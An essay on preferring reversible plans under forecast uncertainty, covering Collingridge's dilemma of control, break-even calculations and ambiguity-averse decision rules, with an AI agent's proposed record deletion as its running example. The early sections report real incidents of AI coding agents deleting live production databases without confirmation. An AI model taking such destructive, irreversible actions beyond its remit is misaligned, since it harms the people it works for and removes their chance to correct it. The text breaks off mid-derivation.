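# Preferring reversible plans when the forecast of their consequences may be wrong

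## The approval decision and the ways a forecast can be wrong

Many plans need approval from someone other than their author. A board votes on a merger, a hospital committee reviews a clinical trial, and an engineer approves a change to a running computer system. They can seldom check the consequences before the plan takes effect, so they rely on a forecast, which may be wrong and often comes from the person seeking approval. One piece of advice for them is to prefer, other things being equal, the plan whose effects someone can later undo.

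The advice appears in several fields. In environmental ethics, the philosopher Holmes Rolston III formulated a "reversibility maxim", under which people should not disturb an ecosystem in a way that would stop them from restoring it if they later wished to (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*). The legal scholar Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, writes that some statements of the precautionary principle, the doctrine that society should guard against serious harms before anyone has proved them, explicitly mention irreversibility. Software engineers have lately had to think about it too, because AI agents (language models connected to tools that let them edit files, change databases or send messages) now propose and carry out steps that may be irreversible.

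Suppose a company asks an AI agent to reduce its storage costs. The agent finds a large batch of records belonging to customers who have bought nothing for seven years, predicts that nobody will need them again, and proposes to delete them. The alternative is to move the records to an archive, from which the company can restore them for 90 days before they are automatically deleted. An engineer must approve one of the two plans.

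The agent is the *planner*, the person or AI system that proposes a plan and predicts its consequences. The engineer is the *approver*, the person or body that decides whether the plan goes ahead. The planner bases its predictions on a *world model*, a representation of how things work. A human planner's world model might be a spreadsheet or long experience of the business. An AI agent's is mostly implicit in its trained network and in whatever it has read about the company's systems. In this case the agent would be assuming, among other things, that customers silent for seven years do not come back, that no other program uses the records, and that it has identified the database correctly.

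That last assumption is less safe than it sounds. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production (live) database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. According to the founder's account in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the agent encountered mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The deletion went through without a confirmation prompt. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gave the hosting provider Railway's account and wrote that people know "production" differs from "staging", the rehearsal copy, whereas an agent often does not know this or has a wrong model of the difference.

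There was no approver in that incident. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that before any high-impact change, the agent should get everything ready, state exactly what it will do and what will change, and wait for explicit approval. One failure they cite suggests why the request has to name the specific action: an agent told to "get rid of" a particular record deleted the whole table. They also observe that an agent that acts on a guess usually leaves no trace of it. An approver may therefore see a confident prediction without the assumptions behind it, and that is when it matters whether someone can undo the plan.

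### Degrees of reversibility

A *reversible plan* is one whose effects someone can undo to some degree, within some time and with some amount of resources. A *permanent plan* is one whose effects nobody can undo with an acceptable amount of resources. Calling a plan reversible means little without specifying the degree, time and resources, but people often leave these out. Buhr and colleagues reviewed 91 scientific articles on environmental change that substantively discussed reversibility or irreversibility, and about three quarters of them defined neither.

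A forecast can first be wrong about how long an action stays reversible. When PocketOS lost its database, Railway let customers delete a volume in two ways. A deletion made through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but one made through the API, the interface meant for other software, destroyed the volume immediately and permanently. The agent used the API. Whether a deletion could be undone therefore depended on how the command arrived and, for the dashboard, on whether anyone noticed within two days. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to both methods, Abdelwahab reported.

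Irreversibility can be defined in relation to time in more than one way. Buhr and colleagues reproduce two definitions from successive reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Under the older one, a change is irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. The newer one compares recovery time with the timescale of interest. The two definitions can give opposite answers when applied to databases. A deletion takes a second and a restoration may take a day, so almost every deletion would be irreversible by the older test but reversible by the newer one, as long as the company can wait a day. The newer test seems the right one for an approver, though it requires her to state her timescale of interest.

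The cost of undoing an action is harder to judge from the plan, partly because it depends on who does it. After the PocketOS deletion, the customer could not have recovered the data at any price. The provider at first indicated that it couldn't either, but it recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Similarly, in ecology, a change that is reversible in principle may not be reversible in practice, since restoration depends on money and public support as well as on what the ecosystem can do.

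A reversal may also be incomplete. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that in July 2026 an agent running on the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a working database for a test one and destroyed it, and that the backups restored only part of the data. Sunstein points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time passes. A company may recover its records, but not the week its staff spent without them. If lost time counted, every plan would be irreversible and the advice to prefer reversible ones would be empty. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) avoid this problem by treating time and computation as sunk costs and considering only the state of the outside world. They call an action reversible if a second action can return the world to its state before the first. Moving records to an archive is reversible by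 this definition as long as the archive lasts. Deleting unique data without a backup is one of their examples of an irreversible action.

Restoration also differs from *compensation*, which leaves the effect in place and makes up for it. Zhai and colleagues give the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a booked ticket for a fee. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a recovery scheme for agents that operate ordinary software. It describes the effects of compensatable actions as persistent, though a second action can counterbalance them. The scheme forbids misleading displays of "undo" for irreversible actions, but its rollback covers compensatable actions as well as reversible ones. It rolls back compensatable actions by carrying out the counterbalancing step. Exact restoration requires more than that. According to Waghmare and Sufi in *Can You Undo It?*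 (2026), there must be a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have already seen or acted on the change.

Whether compensation is good enough depends on what the lost thing was for. In *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, Page and Heyward (2017) build on the political theorist Robert Goodin and take the aim of compensation to be leaving the victim as well off as if the loss had never happened. They distinguish means to an end from parts of the end itself. Some Inuit groups, for example, hunt caribou both for food and as part of their distinctive way of life. Other food can replace the caribou only in the first role.

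The same distinction applies to the customer records. If a customer asks for a repair under a ten-year warranty and the company has deleted her proof of purchase, it can take her word for it and do the repair. The record is still gone, but she has lost nothing, because she wanted it only as a means to get the repair. If the deleted files included the only photographs of her late father, a repair voucher would not make up for losing them. Goodin calls compensation *means-replacing* when it gives people another way to the same end, and *ends-displacing* when it gives them something of value towards different ends. *The Irreplaceability of Place*, an article on the residents of small island states who lose their homeland, argues that neither works for a good of that kind. An approver who hears that a plan is "recoverable" therefore needs to know whether the planner means restoration or compensation,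 and, if compensation, whether the people affected would regard it as compensation.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

The engineer can be unsure of the agent's forecast in several ways, which call for different remedies. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three of the four conditions below. The fourth lies outside its framework.

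Under *risk*, the approver knows the probabilities. Suppose the company has disposed of hundreds of similar batches, and somebody later badly needed the records from one batch in fifty. Nothing sets this batch apart. The engineer does not know whether anyone will need these records, but she knows the chance is 2%.

*Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which of several probability models is right. Perhaps the company has no such history and the engineer has two models to choose from. One is based on private customers, who rarely return, and gives a 1% chance of serious need. The other is based on business customers, who come back with audits and warranty claims, and gives a 10% chance. The batch is a mixture of the two in unknown proportions, so she can calculate the consequences under either model but has no firm basis for weighting them.

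*Misspecification* means that none of the models under consideration is correct. Both of the engineer's models might treat customers' requests as independent of one another, when in fact a product recall would bring thousands at once. The true chance of serious harm could then fall outside the range of 1% to 10%. Every model simplifies, so in one sense every model is misspecified. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote the statistician George Box: "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad." An approver can ignore a model's error of a tenth in the number of routine enquiries, but not its failure to account for a recall.

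*Unawareness* means that nobody has thought of a possible consequence, so it has no probability in the model. Suppose a fraud-detection program, installed by an employee who has since left, reads the old records every night to recognise people the company once banned. Neither the agent nor the engineer knows that the program exists. Deleting the records would quietly let the banned customers back in. The models do not include this failure, which distinguishes it from the misspecification example, where they could describe a rush of customer requests even if they gave it the wrong probability.

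This is why adding more models does not fix unawareness. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues let their decision maker consider any probability distribution, including ones with no scientific motivation, but every distribution covers the same given set of contingencies. If that set leaves out the fraud program, so does every distribution. The engineer may still reasonably suspect that she has missed something, but she cannot include it in the calculation as a specific contingency.

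The difference between misspecification and unawareness depends partly on what people have considered. An agent that mistakes the live database for the test copy has a wrong world model in either case. The error is misspecification if the engineer had thought of the possibility but every model under consideration left it out, and unawareness if nobody had thought of it.

### A numerical example

A numerical example makes the comparison between the two plans precise. The units are arbitrary, and each figure is the final net result. The forecast is that nobody will seriously need the records again.

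| Plan | Forecast right | Forecast wrong, error noticed in time | Forecast wrong, error not noticed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the records (permanent) | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Archive the records (reversible) | 8 | −5 | −100 |

If the forecast is right, deleting the records yields 10, the saving on storage. Archiving them yields 8, because moving them and keeping them for 90 days uses up some of the saving. If the forecast is wrong, deletion yields −100 no matter when the company discovers the error, because there is nothing left to restore. If the company archived the records and discovers the error within 90 days, it restores them and ends up at −5, the cost of the disruption and the repair. After 90 days the archive is empty and the result is −100, the same as for deletion.

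The forecast is wrong with probability *e*, and someone notices a wrong forecast in time with probability *d*. The three columns then have probabilities 1 − *e*, *ed* and *e*(1 − *d*). The archive loses 2 in the first column and gains 95 in the second, and whether that is a good exchange depends on both *e* and *d*.

The engineer cannot always look up *e* or *d*. Under risk, she knows that *e* is 0.02. Under ambiguity, she has two candidate values, 0.01 and 0.10. Under misspecification, it may be that no model gives the right value, and under unawareness, part of *e* comes from events that nobody has listed. The value of *d* depends on how quickly someone discovers the error, as well as on the archive. A customer who phones to ask for her records reveals the error immediately, but a fraud program that has stopped recognising banned customers may fail for months before anyone investigates,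 and by then the 90 days are over.

For simplicity, the example assumes that the forecast is equally likely to be wrong under both plans, and it leaves out any harm the archive itself could cause, such as if someone stole its records.

In this example, the archive protects against errors and omissions in the model, so it can be worth keeping even when the model implies there is nothing left to learn. This advantage is also distinct from the familiar value of waiting for information, a form of what Sunstein calls option value. A planner can calculate the value of waiting within the model, because the model already specifies what news may arrive and how likely each piece is.

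## Why the power to undo protects against a wrong forecast

### Deciding under ignorance

*The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) sets out a theory of how to choose when the forecast is poor and nobody can say where it will fail. The book is about whole technologies, such as nuclear power and the car, but an engineer deciding whether to approve a single deletion has the same problem on a smaller scale.

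Collingridge began from what he called the *dilemma of control*. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify a change. By the time the effects are plain, changing it has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells his main example. In 1908 people could easily have altered the design of the car, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. These effects are now obvious, but they are very hard to change.

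Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to predict the consequences of a new technology better. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people are always liable to error, and concluded that nobody can fully justify a decision in advance. Standard decision theory has the planner list the possible states of the world, give each a probability and choose the plan with the highest expected value. Collingridge replied that planners usually cannot complete the list, a condition he called *ignorance*. It corresponds roughly to unawareness combined with serious misspecification. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that he did not think the dilemma insurmountable. People who cannot foresee their mistakes can still try to make choices whose mistakes they will be able to correct.

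Collingridge described such choices in three ways. A decision is *corrigible* if people would discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, the mistake would do little damage, and they could end that damage quickly and cheaply. A system is *controllable* if its operator can respond to an error quickly and the error does little harm to performance. Decision makers have *flexibility* if they keep many options open. According to Croy, Collingridge regarded the three as equivalent. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) read him as distinguishing corrigibility, which concerns the repair of particular errors, from controllability, which concerns how cheaply and promptly society can change a technology's whole direction. In the storage example, corrigibility would then apply to restoring one batch of records, and controllability to calling off the agent's entire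 clean-up. The company has flexibility if it can still go back to keeping everything.

### The premises

Applied to an approver, the theory yields an argument with four premises:

1. The forecast may be wrong.
2. If it is wrong, the error will show itself while someone can still undo the plan.
3. Undoing the plan works.
4. The loss averted outweighs the price of keeping the undo.

If all four hold, the approver should prefer the reversible plan. Each of them holds in some cases and fails in others.

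**The forecast may be wrong.** This was plainly true of any forecast made about cars in 1908. Almost any forecast could be wrong, but in many cases the chance of error is too small to matter. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that prediction is less hopeless than Collingridge held, because new machines often do harm through familiar mechanisms. A new engine still burns a known fuel and gives off known gases. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table," Parson writes, and he counts most of the major successes in managing environmental and safety risks over the previous forty years as cases of this kind. The chance of error can also differ between parts of a single forecast. An agent considering whether to delete some records can be almost certain how much storage that would free, but much less certain that nobody will want them.

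**The error will become apparent in time.** Civil aviation comes close to satisfying this premise. Airlines and regulators carefully track even failures that kill nobody, and a few competent organisations operate standardised designs, so they can soon apply a lesson from one aircraft to others. The premise failed for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Industry was already using them on a large scale when the chemists Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s that chlorine from them destroys ozone in the stratosphere. Parson describes similar cases with smog from car exhausts and organic chemicals that build up in animals. About thirty years after Rachel Carson drew attention to the harm these chemicals did, it emerged that some of them also disrupt hormones. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), many of the risks of generative AI likewise became apparent only after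 companies had deployed it widely.

Sometimes carrying out a plan hides the error in its forecast. Collingridge called one example the *hedging circle*, in which energy planners make a generous forecast of demand and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so demand rises as forecast and nobody learns that a smaller system would have been enough. An approver who is relying on noticing an error should therefore ask whether what she would observe if the forecast were wrong differs from what she would observe if it were right.

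The economic case for delaying an irreversible step also depends on an opportunity to learn more, according to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Economists call the value of waiting for this information *quasi-option value*. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) accordingly advises investors to commit only when deferring costs more than the information is worth. But some errors appear only when somebody acts. The engineer could wait a year without learning that the forgotten fraud program reads the old records. If she moves them to the archive, the program fails the same night, and she has 90 days to find out why.

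In the 1970s, biologists worried that the first experiments in recombinant DNA, which combine genetic material from different organisms, might release something catastrophic. They stopped the work while experts assessed the danger, then resumed it under tighter laboratory safety rules. They could stop because they were a small, closely connected group that depended largely on public funds. Parson contrasts this with gene-editing kits that sell for about $200. Once thousands of hobbyists own these kits, no authority will be able to recall them.

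Another obstacle to undoing a decision is what Collingridge called *entrenchment*. Other things come to depend on a technology, so changing it means changing them too. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a public service that wants to leave its cloud provider. It may have to rewrite its applications, transfer large datasets, replace its identity and monitoring services and retrain its staff. The government still has the legal right to leave, but it may have no practical way to do so without disrupting the service.

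Entrenchment also makes it harder to discover an error in time to undo it. In the storage example, the archive lasts 90 days regardless of what anyone does. With a technology, the deadline for undoing depends on how fast other people build on it, and wide use often reveals the harm. Because of this dilemma of control, an approver who has estimated how long an error will take to appear still cannot assume that the undo will be available then.

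The loss averted can easily outweigh the drawbacks of keeping a plan reversible, as in the storage example, where the archive costs 2 and may save 95. But Collingridge conceded that flexibility is usually expensive. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few large ones, but it gives up economies of scale. Flexibility can also cause delay. Croy cites the race to the Moon and the search for a cure for AIDS as cases so urgent that proceeding less flexibly could be at least as reasonable.

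### The break-even point

The numerical example combines these premises in one condition. With *e* again the chance of a wrong forecast and *d* the chance that someone notices it in time, the expected values are:

- Delete: 10(1 − *e*) − 100*e*
- Archive: 8(1 − *e*) − 5*ed* − 100*e*(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves 95*de* − 2(1 − *e*). The archive is therefore better when

95*de* > 2(1 − *e*), that is, when *e* > 2 / (2 + 95*d*).

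The left side of the first inequality is the expected saving from timely reversals, and the right side is the expected loss from keeping the archive when it doesn't help. If *d* is 0.8, the threshold is 2/78, or about 2.6%, so an engineer who is 97% confident in the agent's forecast should still choose the archive.

The threshold depends heavily on *d*. It would be 2.1% if errors were always noticed in time, 4% if half of them were, and about 17% if one in ten were. If nobody ever noticed an error in time, the archive could not be the better choice, however bad the forecast was.

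This reasoning uses only expected value. It doesn't require the engineer to be cautious by temperament or to have *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for bets with known probabilities over similar bets with unknown ones. The condition can also favour deletion. In the case of pure risk described earlier, where *e* is known to be 2%, she should delete the records, though the margin is tiny if every error would come to light. In the ambiguous case, with models at 1% and 10% and *d* at 0.8, the archive is better once she gives the more pessimistic model a weight above about 17%, because her average *e* then passes 2.6%. Decision rules for people who don't trust any single set of weights, such as maxmin expected utility, can strengthen the case for the archive, but the case doesn't depend on them.

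The 95 in the condition multiplies only errors that someone notices in time. An engineer may suspect that the deletion will have some bad consequence nobody has thought of, and raise *e* to allow for it. But if that kind of consequence would stay hidden for a year, she should also lower *d*, and the case for archiving barely improves. General doubt about the forecast supports the reversible plan only to the extent that someone would notice the unknown errors before the deadline.

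In general, the reversible plan is better when the odds that the forecast is wrong, *e*/(1 − *e*), are greater than *c*/(*dL*). Here *c* is the loss from keeping the undo available when the forecast is right, and *L* is the loss that a timely reversal prevents when the forecast is wrong. In the example with *d* at 0.8, the threshold is odds of 1 to 38.

### Good surprises as well as bad

Every surprise in the storage example is bad, but forecasts also err in the other direction. Good and bad surprises can cancel out for a permanent plan, but they don't for a reversible one, so the power to undo is still useful when surprises go both ways.

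Suppose the agent proposes to replace the company's billing program. It forecasts a net benefit of 10 if the company removes the old program at once, and 8 if it pays to keep the old program ready in case it has to switch back. The forecast is unbiased but poor, because the true result is equally likely to be 60 higher or 60 lower.

If the company removes the old program, it ends up at 70 or −50, which averages to the forecast of 10. If it keeps the old program ready, it ends up at 68 after a good surprise. After a bad surprise, there is a 0.8 probability that someone notices in time and the company switches back, ending up at −5. Otherwise it ends up at −52. The average after a bad surprise is therefore 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−52) = −14.4. Keeping the old program ready is worth (68 − 14.4)/2 = 26.8 on average, compared with 10 for removing it.

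The company switches back only after bad surprises, so it keeps the gains and avoids most of the losses. The option to switch back is worth more when the surprises could be larger, even if the average forecast stays the same. If the result could differ from the forecast by only 18 in either direction, the two plans would be equally good. If it could differ by less than that, keeping the old program would be a waste of money, and the company should remove it.

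The calculation assumes that the company can tell a bad result from a good one. If it switched back at every early problem, it would lose the gains too. The calculation also assumes that the reversible plan captures nearly all of the benefit when the result is better than forecast. Keeping the old program on standby does this, but a trial with a tenth of the customers would miss most of the benefit while it lasted.

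### The unknown price of correction

Croy agrees that corrigibility is important but argues that Collingridge cannot recommend it in the way he does. Corrigibility costs money, for monitoring and for being ready to respond. Its value depends on how much an error costs and how long it takes to correct. If nobody in 1908 could foresee that cars would pollute the air, nobody could estimate what it would cost to monitor that pollution. The price of corrigibility is therefore hardest to find out when a technology is new, which is when its developer most needs to know it.

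A developer can't spend the whole budget on detecting and correcting errors, so he needs some idea of how frequent and how serious they will be to decide how much to spend. Knowing that mistakes are inevitable isn't enough, because they may be trivial. Croy is also sceptical of the advice to keep options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number left is always practically infinite. People want to keep the *desirable* options, and they need to make predictions to know which those are.

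The objection to the break-even condition is that somebody has to supply *c*, *d*, *L* and *e*. The storage example stipulated the 2 and the 95. Under real ignorance, the approver would have neither number and couldn't use a formula with four unknowns to decide.

In a passage Croy quotes, Collingridge answered that one can judge a system's flexibility by examining the system, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. Croy replies that people develop technologies to achieve goals at a reasonable cost, and that flexibility is valuable only if it helps them do so. Whether flexibility is worth its cost depends on how the surroundings affect the system.

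Genus and Stirling reassess Collingridge's work as a whole and find that later writers often cite his dilemma of control and neglect the rest. They stress that he wanted people to learn from similar past decisions. A planner who knows nothing yet about how a new technology will perform may still know how similar decisions have tended to go wrong. They also recount that he identified inflexible technologies by their long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Someone approving a plan can check for all of these signs when it arrives. He applied them to cases that included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Where the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice proves wrong.

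The satellite telephone venture Iridium illustrates this last piece of advice. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2016), in *Big is Fragile*, report that Motorola spent $6 billion on rolling out its satellites and that the venture went bankrupt within three years of its launch. Motorola could see that it would have sunk billions if Iridium failed, without foreseeing why it might fail. The case shows that an approver can sometimes estimate the size of a loss without predicting its cause, though one failure does not show that a smaller system would have been the better bet. Following the essayist Nassim Taleb, Ansar and colleagues argue more generally that it is easier to detect that something will break badly than to predict the event that will break it. They also warn that systems designed by experts will normally contain hidden weaknesses. An approver who inspects a system can therefore still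 miss a weakness, including one in the means of undoing the plan.

This reply doesn't fully restore Collingridge's position. Croy is right that an approver with no idea how often or how badly forecasts fail would have no reason to pay for an undo. But the prediction she needs is much less demanding than the one Collingridge rejected. She needs to know only whether errors of this general kind are common and serious enough to pass the threshold, not which error will occur. Rough figures may be enough. Suppose the engineer has put the price of the archive at half its true value, which is 4. With *d* at 0.8, the threshold rises from 2.6% to 5%. If she has also put the averted loss at twice its true value, the threshold rises to 9.5%. An engineer who knows that about one in ten such forecasts fails can make both mistakes and still be right to choose the archive. If the failure rate were nearer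 3%, either mistake alone would make the archive the wrong choice, and Croy's objection would be a strong one.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, worry that Collingridge's criteria, taken seriously, could end the development of new technologies. Genus and Stirling see a tension between Collingridge's preference for small steps and problems such as climate change, which seem to require urgent, large-scale change. They suggest that many small steps can add up to a radical change, but admit that this only partly relieves the tension.

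Croy's own proposal is more moderate. He thinks people who know very little should pursue varied alternatives and make sure that some of them are corrigible. As they learn more, they can concentrate on the paths that look best. This suits a company with hundreds of batches of old records, which can delete some, archive others and compare the results. It helps an engineer with a single batch less, because she can choose only one plan for any given record.

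## Decision rules for an approver who does not trust one model

Under the break-even condition with *d* at 0.8, the engineer should archive the records if the chance of a wrong forecast is above about 2.6%. To apply this rule, she needs to know that chance or have weights for averaging her models. She can't apply it if one model gives 1%, another gives 10%, and she has no firm reason for any particular weights. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for this situation, and much of their work responds to a problem about choosing between two urns.

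### Ellsberg's two urns

Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes two urns, each containing 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each colour. Urn I holds an unknown mixture, with anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. The player bets on a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if it matches.

People typically don't mind which colour they bet on within either urn. But most would rather bet on Urn II than Urn I, whether the bet is on red or on black. No assignment of probabilities fits these preferences. If red is more likely in Urn II than in Urn I, then black is less likely there, so someone comparing only probabilities would choose Urn I to bet on black.

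Ellsberg concluded that people respond to ambiguity as well as to the size of the prize and their estimate of its likelihood. He thought ambiguity depended on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the information behind the estimate. Many people will give up some chance of winning to avoid it. They still bet on red from Urn II when it holds 49 red balls and 51 black ones, though they switch to Urn I if the known odds become bad enough. A small sample from Urn I, such as one red and one black ball, makes them only slightly less reluctant to bet on it.

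Whether this is rational is disputed, but the reasoning is easy to follow. Ellsberg imagined a cautious person defending her choice by saying that it protects her "if my best guesses should be rotten". The worst result she can reasonably expect from it is not much worse than her best guess, whereas the other action could turn out to be terrible. The engineer could say the same of the archive. To apply this reasoning, she needs a rule for how much weight to give the bad possibilities.

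### The worst plausible model

The simplest rule gives them all the weight. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that they published in final form in 1989, suggest that a person facing Urn I has too little information to settle on one probability distribution, so she considers a whole set of them. *Maxmin expected utility* values each plan by its expected utility under the distribution in that set that is least favourable to it:

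value of a plan = the minimum of E_q[*u*] over all models *q* in the set *Q*

Here *u* is the utility of an outcome, a number that measures how good it is, and E_q[*u*] is the expected utility according to model *q*. The person chooses the plan with the highest value. If her set for Urn I runs from 40 to 60 red balls, she values a bet on either colour as if it had a 40% chance of winning, so she prefers Urn II for both bets.

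*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) describes the rule as a game against a malignant Nature, who sees which plan the person has chosen and then picks the state of the world that is worst for that person. The person chooses as if this opponent existed, but need not believe that it does.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. The two most important are *uncertainty aversion* and *certainty-independence*. Uncertainty aversion says that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Someone might accept this because mixing can remove ambiguity. For example, a person who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back in Urn I has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Certainty-independence says that mixing two options with the same sure outcome never reverses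 the preference between them. Ordinary expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third option, but Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the requirement because the stronger version rules out a preference for hedging.

In the storage example, suppose the engineer considers every value of *e* from 0 to 0.1 plausible and takes *d* to be 0.8. The expected values simplify to 10 − 110*e* for deletion and 8 − 32*e* for the archive. Both fall as *e* rises, so the worst model for each plan has *e* = 0.1. Under that model, deletion has an expected value of −1 and the archive 4.8, so maxmin selects the archive.

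Because the same model is the worst for both plans, the rule gives the same answer here as an ordinary expected-value calculation with *e* at 0.1. Only the upper end of the range affects the choice. If the range stopped at 2%, deletion would win by 7.8 to 7.4, but if it stopped at 3%, the archive would win by 7.0 to 6.7. An engineer who uses maxmin therefore still has to defend the highest error rate she is willing to take seriously, and that rate is hard to choose.

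### Mixing the worst case with something better

Someone who looks only at the worst model ignores whatever evidence she has for the others. A common compromise, *alpha-maxmin*, values a plan by

α × (its worst expected utility) + (1 − α) × (its best expected utility)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how cautious she is. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, trace the approach to Leonid Hurwicz's work of 1951 on decisions under complete ignorance. In the storage example, the best model for both plans has *e* at 0, which gives 10 for deletion and 8 for the archive. The values are therefore 10 − 11α and 8 − 3.2α, and the archive wins if α is above about 0.26. An engineer who gives the best case nearly three times the weight of the worst case should still archive the records.

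Ellsberg's own proposal replaces the best case with the person's best estimate, weighted by her confidence in it. The worst case gets the remaining weight. Suppose the engineer's best estimate of *e* is 2%. On that estimate alone, she would delete the records, by 7.8 to 7.4. In the worst case, *e* is 10%, and she should archive the records instead if she gives that case a weight of more than about 7%. This threshold is low because 2% is already close to the break-even point.

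Other rules leave the plans unranked. Under Bardier and colleagues' main proposal, one plan ranks above another only if both its worst case and its best case are better. The archive has the better worst case and deletion has the better best case, so the rule does not rank them. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs a stricter test with maxmin. It calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every model in the set, and subjectively rational if its minimum expected utility is at least as high. Deletion is better when *e* is below 2.6% and the archive is better when *e* is above it, so neither plan is objectively rational, but the archive is subjectively rational.

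The lack of a verdict can be useful to an approver. The engineer learns from it that her answer depends on whether more than about one in forty forecasts of this kind goes wrong, so she can ask the planner for evidence of how often they do.

### Weighting the models and disliking the spread

With maxmin it is hard to tell what the set of models stands for. If one engineer considers error rates up to 5% and another considers rates up to 10%, the second may have worse information, or she may simply be more cautious. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate the two. Their rule values a plan by

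E_μ[ φ( E_q[*u*] ) ]

The engineer first calculates the plan's expected utility under each model *q*. She then applies a function φ to each result and averages the transformed results, weighting each by μ, the probability she assigns to that model being right. The weights reflect her information, and the shape of φ reflects her attitude to ambiguity.

If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ is *concave* (it rises more and more slowly), a fall in expected utility from one model to the next lowers φ by more than an equal rise increases it. If two plans have the same average expected utility across models, the engineer will therefore prefer the one whose expected utility varies less from model to model.

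Suppose she gives the 10% model a weight of 0.1 and the 1% model a weight of 0.9. The average of *e* is 1.9%, and on ordinary expected value she should delete the records, by 7.9 to 7.4. For φ, take φ(*x*) = −exp(−*ax*), which represents constant ambiguity aversion of strength *a*. Converted back into the units of the table, the results are:

| Ambiguity aversion | Delete | Archive |
|---|---|---|
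| none | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| *a* = 0.1 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| *a* = 0.2 | 6.5 | 7.3 |

With *a* at 0.1 the plans are nearly equal, with a gap of about 0.01 before rounding. At 0.2 the archive is clearly ahead, although the engineer's beliefs have not changed. Deletion is worth 8.9 under one model and −1 under the other, while the archive is worth 7.7 and 4.8. The more the engineer dislikes variation between the models, the worse deletion looks. As *a* grows without limit, her rule approaches maxmin over the two models, which is why Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin with a given set as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

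Larry Epstein later devised urn experiments that he thought raised difficulties for the smooth rule. The reply, *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, argues that the rule handles them naturally and that they show some of its advantages over maxmin. A more pressing problem for the engineer is that the rule requires the weights μ, which she complained she had no firm basis for setting. Klibanoff and colleagues infer a person's weights from how she would bet on which model is right. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the rule a foundation in preferences over ordinary acts and study the special case in which the person believes that data could reveal the true model.

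The storage decision may well be such a case. Since the 1% model describes private customers and the 10% model describes businesses, someone could count each type in a sample of the records. If that takes an afternoon, the engineer should order the count before she worries about the shape of φ. The count would not help if neither model were right even for its own type of customer.

### Charging for distance from one model

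The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent approached that problem from engineering. Robust control theory deals with the design of controllers that still work when the designer's model of the machine is somewhat wrong, and Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, bring its ideas into decision theory. Their *multiplier rule* begins with a single reference model *q*. It then allows for every other probability distribution *p*, but adds a charge for each according to its distance from *q*:

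value = the minimum over all *p* of { E_p[*u*] + *k* × R(*p*, *q*) }

The distance R is the *relative entropy*, the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the possible outcomes. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) treats the minimum as the choice of a second player in a zero-sum game, who distorts the reference model to harm the decision maker. The number *k* is the penalty on this player for each unit of distortion. When *k* is high, he can do little, and the rule approaches ordinary expected utility. As *k* falls, he can distort the model more, and the decision maker has to guard against models further from her own.

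Finding the minimum does not require a search through every distribution. The opponent would like to move probability towards the worst outcomes. The harm he does by moving a little probability to an outcome is proportional to how bad that outcome is. His marginal cost, on the other hand, rises only with the logarithm of *p*/*q*, the factor by which he has already inflated its probability. He stops when the two balance, and at that point log(*p*/*q*) equals −*u*/*k* plus a constant, so that

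*p* is proportional to *q* × exp(−*u*/*k*)

Putting this back into the definition gives a formula that the engineer can work out from the reference model alone:

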